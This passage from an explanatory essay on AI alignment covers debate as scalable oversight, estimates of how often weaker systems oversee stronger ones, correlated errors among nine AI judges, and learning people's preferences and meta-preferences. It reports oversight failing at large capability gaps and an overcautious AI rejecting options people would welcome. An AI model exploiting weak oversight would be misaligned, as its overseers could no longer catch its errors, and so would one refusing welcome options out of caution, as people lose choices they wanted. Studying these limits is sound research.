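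Debate is one way to extend what people understand. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which answer is right, in the hope that it is easier to expose a false argument than to defend one. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

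Later results give less reason for confidence when the gap in ability is large. In 2025, Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues used four games to estimate how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess means the stronger player would score about 91%, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debating game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. These estimates come from a model fitted to games between AI systems, so they are only a rough guide to how well people would do with help.

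A person could instead ask several AIs for advice and trust them if they agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. The number of independent votes that a group of k judges is worth is

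k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where c is the average correlation between their errors. Here c was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be wrong together. Some of the sentence pairs had also divided the annotators, so a few of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings.

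These tests all had an answer key, but an assisted judgement about one's own preferences might have no correct answer to check it against. A debate about gene editing would make sure the farmer heard both sides, but the order in which she heard them could still affect her judgement.

### Trying things on a small scale

Caution can also make an AI reject things that people would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that plans for the worst avoids an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Steiner similarly notes that methods that stop an AI from having large effects would hinder anyone who wanted it to change the world a great deal. And if every available option is unfamiliar, an AI can't use a rule against unfamiliar options to choose between them.

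A small trial can sometimes reduce this loss. The two models' predictions for the retired man differ by 0.27 points for a day with 3 hours of company and by 2.16 points, eight times as much, for a day with 6 hours. If his mood varies equally on both kinds of day, one 6-hour day gives as much evidence about which model is right as 64 3-hour days. Six hours is also better than 3 under both models, so the trial is a good idea whichever is closer to the truth. After a few such days, the assistant would know much more about whether to arrange more company, without having put him through a 16-hour day.

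Trials work when the person can judge the result and reverse the choice. The farmer can't try out an edit to a grandchild's genes and then undo it. If a woman has a child to find out whether she wants one, the experience may change the preferences she uses to judge it.

Steiner considers leaving choices like these to an AI that imitates human reasoning but thinks for longer and makes fewer mistakes. It would presumably hesitate where a thoughtful person would. He thinks this would do fairly well if someone could build it, but he worries that an AI pushed far beyond human ability might stop reflecting the values behind the reasoning it copied.

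### How people want to be interpreted

People can have preferences about the choice between averaging and caution. These are meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how others interpret them. The smoker may want his assistant to give more weight to his wish to quit than to what he buys. Steiner gives the example of someone who likes both dancing and the taste of sugar. A second-by-second model of her life might imply that she should give up dancing and stay at home eating sugar. She would reject that conclusion, and probably also object to an AI modelling her this way.

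An AI has to learn meta-preferences from what people say and do, like any other preference, but it has less evidence for them. The traveller makes hundreds of bookings and may never say how she wants her assistant to interpret them. Her meta-preferences can also conflict. She might want the assistant to respect her habits and also to notice when they no longer serve her.

Learning how people want to be interpreted is also circular, because the AI needs some way of interpreting them before it can learn this. Suppose the smoker says, "Go by what I say, not by what I buy." An assistant that already trusts his words will accept this, while one that trusts only his purchases will disregard it and keep buying cigarettes. Both are consistent, and nothing else he says or buys will give either a reason to change. Steiner accepts the circularity and thinks some dependence on the starting point is unavoidable,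 since even the decision to learn from people, rather than from the evolutionary process that produced them, depends on a prior assumption.

Developers can hope to keep an AI in familiar situations with one technique and prevent obvious harm with another, but a person may have preferences about how the whole system reasons about her. A language model can describe these preferences well, but Steiner sees no satisfactory way yet to make such a description change how the model represents her.

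Meta-preferences can fail in unfamiliar situations for the same reason other preferences do. If the traveller once told her assistant to do nothing when in doubt, she was probably thinking of a window seat or a meal on the train. Under inverse reward design, that instruction is hardly any evidence about what she would want on the night of the storm, when doing nothing means losing the room.
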